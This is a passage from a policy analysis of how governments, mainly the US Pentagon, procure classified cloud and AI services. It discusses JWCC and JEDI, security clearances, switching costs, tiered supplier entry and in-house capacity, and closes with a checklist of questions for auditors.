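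A few orders can't show how often the four companies compete. In January, the Pentagon's inspector general began an audit of sole-source cloud awards to meet a reporting requirement from Congress (Department of War Office of Inspector General's *Project Announcement* (2026)), but doesn't seem to have published the results. It's also unclear whether JWCC lowered prices, because JEDI never ran and there are no prices from it to compare. The clearest benefit is that the Pentagon has a working contract, which it never got from JEDI.

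### Separating secret work from open work

Officials have to decide which parts of a job need secrets before bidders can work from a cleaned version. A ministry that wants to test models for biological risk could openly buy the software that runs the tests, along with harmless practice questions in the same format. Suppliers could show their skill on the practice questions, and one security-cleared team could later replace those with the real ones. DSIT came close to this in 2024, when it gave any supplier free access to the tender documents for its chemistry and biology tests.

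The Missile Defense Agency combined work ranging from sensitive unclassified projects to top secret programmes with extra access restrictions in one order. It may have had a good reason, since the order includes systems for moving data between levels of secrecy. But a supplier that could serve only the lower levels had no smaller order to bid for.

Separating the work takes staff time, because someone has to write two specifications and someone with clearance has to make sure the two halves fit together. The separation fails if the open half gives away the secret. For example, a public request for experts on one rare toxin reveals which toxin the government is worried about. It can also fail if the open team builds something that doesn't suit the real questions and nobody is allowed to explain the problem to them.

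### Clearing only the winner

If bidders don't need secrets to prepare their offers, officials can choose the best bid and then start clearance only for the winner. This saves the losing firms the cost of getting cleared and the government the work of checking them. Britain's Ministry of Defence allows a version of this by letting firms bid before they are cleared.

JEDI was stricter, because a company had to pass the security gates to have its bid considered. The inspector general found the gates reasonable and thought they did not overly restrict competition. But a gate excluded Oracle, and the Pentagon never learned whether Oracle could have met the requirement by the time the work began, because the rules did not require bidders to show this.

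The main drawback is delay. An American contractor's first Top Secret clearance takes 243 days on average, so a one-year contract could be two-thirds over before a new specialist saw anything secret. The winner can spend some of that time on the part of the work that isn't secret. Keeping the runner-up's offer valid gives the buyer an alternative if the winner fails its checks. Without one, officials who have already announced a winner will be under pressure to approve it regardless of the results.

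### Sponsored clearances and shared rooms

Officials can also enlarge the pool before a competition starts by sponsoring promising firms and giving them access to a secure room in a government building. Suppose this costs the ministry £200,000 a firm. Adding four firms to a pool of three then costs £800,000, and going from three bidders to seven saves £750,000 on the contract in the price example. The ministry loses £50,000 if it buys the testing once but gains £700,000 if it buys it twice, so a department should sponsor firms for a series of contracts.

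The rules already allow parts of this, but firms told MITRE that contracting staff often lack the time or knowledge to sponsor a firm. A government that wants a larger pool would need to give a particular office the money and staff to sponsor firms, and tell it how many to bring in.

AI work also needs powerful computers inside those rooms. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026) calls for rapidly expanding secure AI computing for sensitive work. If the government owned some of that capacity, a small laboratory could use it without building its own classified system.

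A shared facility is an attractive target, though, because one break-in could expose several suppliers' work. It can also create another queue. If ten firms need the ministry's only room, the official who schedules it decides which of them can compete.

### Entry by level of sensitivity

Firms could also start with less sensitive work and move up as they pass more checks, which is how the UCM contracts are meant to work. Hyperscale providers are in the first tier, and the second is for software companies and smaller cloud providers whose services already have a provisional authorisation. Newer companies can join the third tier while they are still seeking authorisation, so that government customers can try their products earlier. These companies can move up to the second tier once they get it.

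In May 2026, DISA's *JWCC Draft Performance Work Statement (PWS)* (2026) described the part of the plan for newcomers and small businesses as open to those that "meet PA standards", meaning the standards for provisional authorisation. But in June, Jeff Marshall, who runs DISA's cloud services, told MeriTalk that these firms could join before meeting those standards. DISA expects to ask for bids on the two lower tiers in early 2027 and award contracts that summer, so nobody yet knows whether firms will move up.

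The third tier may not help small firms compete. It lets a company in sooner but doesn't shorten the authorisation process, so a small firm could spend years there with few sales. Customers may also prefer to wait for products they can use on real work. DISA is considering whether to accept firms already approved by civilian or intelligence agencies, which could help more because it would remove a repeated check. Either way, DISA will need enough staff to supervise firms at several levels, and it should publish how many firms move up each year and how long they wait.

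### Several suppliers and portable data

A second supplier is much less useful if switching to it is expensive. Suppose an office pays $10 million a year for cloud services, plans to use them for five more years and would have to spend $3 million to move. Its current supplier can charge up to $600,000 (6%) a year more than a rival before the office would save money by moving. If moving cost $500,000, the supplier could charge only 1% more.

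Real switching costs can be far higher. In 2025 the Naval Sea Systems Command gave AWS a $75.7 million JWCC order, without competition, to move the command's systems into a new cloud environment. Officials estimated that using a different provider would cost $75 million and take at least 36 months, according to GAO's *G2 Ops, Inc* (2026). If that cost came on top of the order, a rival would have had to do the work almost free to win. GAO didn't examine the estimate because the company that protested had no JWCC contract, and so had no right to challenge the lack of competition.

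Ramsay Eyre's *Promoting Competition in Federal AI Procurement* suggests contract terms that would help. Agencies would buy from more than one cloud provider and forbid egress fees, the charges for moving data out of a provider's system. Each provider would have to treat other companies' products as well as it treats its own. The government would keep its data separate from other customers' and stop suppliers from using it to improve their commercial products. Eyre thinks officials could start with individual contracts, where they already have broad freedom to set the terms.

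The Pentagon has adopted some of this approach. UCM Core makes data transfer and portability one of the supplier's seven main tasks. JWCC's original terms excluded migration services (Department of Defense, 2023), but the Navy's later order suggests that officials changed those terms or interpreted them broadly.

Portable data doesn't make AI models interchangeable, as the Pentagon found during its slow move away from Claude. A buyer can make switching easier by keeping its own test questions and running them on a second model every few months, so it knows in advance what would break.

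Using several suppliers also has drawbacks. Agencies with more than one cloud provider have had trouble making the systems work together, according to HSToday's *GAO*. Roslyn Layton, a technology researcher who supports the Pentagon's use of several AI suppliers, acknowledges in a Federal News Network commentary that this approach makes integration harder and coordination more complex. The buyer also needs more people to check the products, since a few properly tested models may be more useful than many that aren't. When the Pentagon went from one AI supplier on its most secret networks to eight, it didn't add matching evaluation staff, infrastructure or legal capacity, according to War on the Rocks.

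### Published criteria and expiry dates

If a buyer publishes its entry criteria, a firm can work out whether it could qualify before it spends money trying, and it can challenge a requirement that seems unfair. Oracle could fight JEDI's entry criteria in court because the Pentagon had written them down. It lost, but the judges and the inspector general had to explain why the requirements were reasonable. For JWCC, the Pentagon picked the four companies after market research that a spokesman called "exhaustive", without publishing criteria that another company could try to meet.

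A ministry can usually protect its secrets if it publishes the level of security and skill it requires but withholds the threats and the test questions. Published criteria can still be unfair, because officials can write them to suit one contractor, as two members of Congress worried they had done with some JEDI requirements. An auditor should therefore count how many firms meet each criterion and ask for the reason behind any that only one or two can meet.

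Every restriction also needs an end date, because the reasons for it can disappear. A test question may leak, or ten more laboratories may get clearance. The restriction should lapse on that date unless a named official renews it and explains in writing what would go wrong without it.

Expiry dates often fail because nobody has prepared a replacement. Officials then give the current supplier a "bridge contract" to avoid a gap in service. In September 2026 the Department of War Office of Inspector General (2026) criticised the Defense Health Agency's plan to award a second consecutive bridge contract without competition. The office warned that bridge contracts limit competition and make the department more dependent on one supplier.

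Officials have to start preparing a replacement about 19 months before the restriction expires if a high-value Pentagon competition and then a new Top Secret clearance each take the average time. The schedule for JWCC's successor has already slipped. In August 2025 a DISA official expected to make the awards in early 2027, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon officials gearing up for JWCC Next enterprise cloud program solicitation*, but by June 2026 DISA was aiming for summer 2027. The official also wanted a longer contract so the department could avoid a transition every five years. That would save work but give companies outside the contract fewer chances to get in.

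### Small open calls

Buyers can use small, unclassified awards to find new suppliers, then sponsor the best of them for secret work. A ministry could pay twenty teams £50,000 each, £1 million in total, to find weaknesses in a public model, and then sponsor the best three for clearance. Samples of real work are better evidence of skill than written bids. The US Air Force's Open awards were about this size, and winning one made a firm much more likely to get a later Pentagon contract.

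The difficulty comes after the small award. In 2021 G2 Ops, a small Virginia company, won a follow-on contract through the government's small-business research programme, under which it supported the Naval Sea Systems Command's cloud systems. When the Navy moved to a new environment, it gave the work to AWS. G2 Ops argued that the programme entitled it to the contract. GAO disagreed, because the programme's preference covers only technology that a firm developed under it, and the Navy wasn't buying any of G2 Ops' technology.

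GAO's decision may well have been right. But G2 Ops had useful experience with the Navy's systems and couldn't bid for the order, because only the four JWCC companies could. An open call adds developers to the vetted pool only if the winners can join the larger contract. Officials should therefore reserve some places, or some money for sponsorship, before they announce the call.

### Building more inside government

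A government could also do more of the secret work itself. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) argues that the military's dependence on AI companies is part of a shift that began in the late 1970s. The government increasingly paid companies to develop its technology and let its own ability to build and maintain weapons decline. Supporters expected competition to bring cheaper and faster innovation, but defence firms merged and costs didn't fall.

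Toh and Mullins point out that taxpayers paid to develop Maven, but Palantir owns it and licenses it to the military. They want the government to rebuild its ability to develop, maintain and oversee the most important parts of its AI systems, starting with the data. Under their proposal, the government would still buy commercial technology where that saves money or brings in useful ideas. They accept that this approach would involve some inefficiency and high initial costs.

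This history is a good argument against relying on a few contractors, but it doesn't prove that government teams would have done better. A government laboratory can also become a monopoly. Its managers may have little reason to improve if no rival can take over the work, and secrecy can hide their mistakes as easily as a contractor's.

Pay also limits government hiring, because governments recruit from the same small group of specialists as AI companies, which can usually offer much more than civil service pay scales allow. Brookings lists staff shortages among the obstacles to AI in federal agencies. The White House has ordered the creation of a reserve of outside experts for emergencies. Americans for Responsible Innovation takes this as an admission that the government can't permanently hire all the AI talent it would need in a crisis. A reserve could help, but its members would need clearances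 before the crisis began.

Computing power may be harder still. Training GPT-4, a model from 2023, reportedly cost about five times CAISI's budget. Even a government that built its own data centres would depend on private suppliers, because Nvidia designs most of the chips. Eyre put its share of the design market at 80 to 95%.

These limits apply much more to building a frontier model than to testing one or controlling how the military uses it. A small government team can write secret test questions, keep the data in a form that any supplier can use, and check contractors' work. The Navy has tried something similar with its new cloud environment, which the government designed and owns, although the Navy still pays AWS to move its systems there. DISA also wants to manage established systems itself while companies continue research and experiments.

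In-house skill can also make outside competition safer. A ministry that employs ten good AI testers can separate secret work from open work, judge an unfamiliar supplier, and notice when a well-known one does a poor job. Eyre recommends that before any purchase, agencies ask whether they could build the system themselves or do without AI.

### Questions for any proposed restriction

A buyer or auditor can ask:

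1. Which secrets would a new supplier see, and could it bid without seeing them?
2. What harm would one more fully vetted supplier do?
3. How many organisations could do the work well, and how many of them can get every approval before it starts?
4. Which approval stops the most good suppliers, and what would it cost the government to help them get it?
5. Can a rejected supplier see the entry criteria and challenge them?
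6. How many suppliers actually bid for each order?
7. How much would it cost to replace the main supplier, and who has checked that estimate?
8. When does the restriction end, and who is preparing the next competition?
9. Who in government knows enough to tell whether the work is any good?
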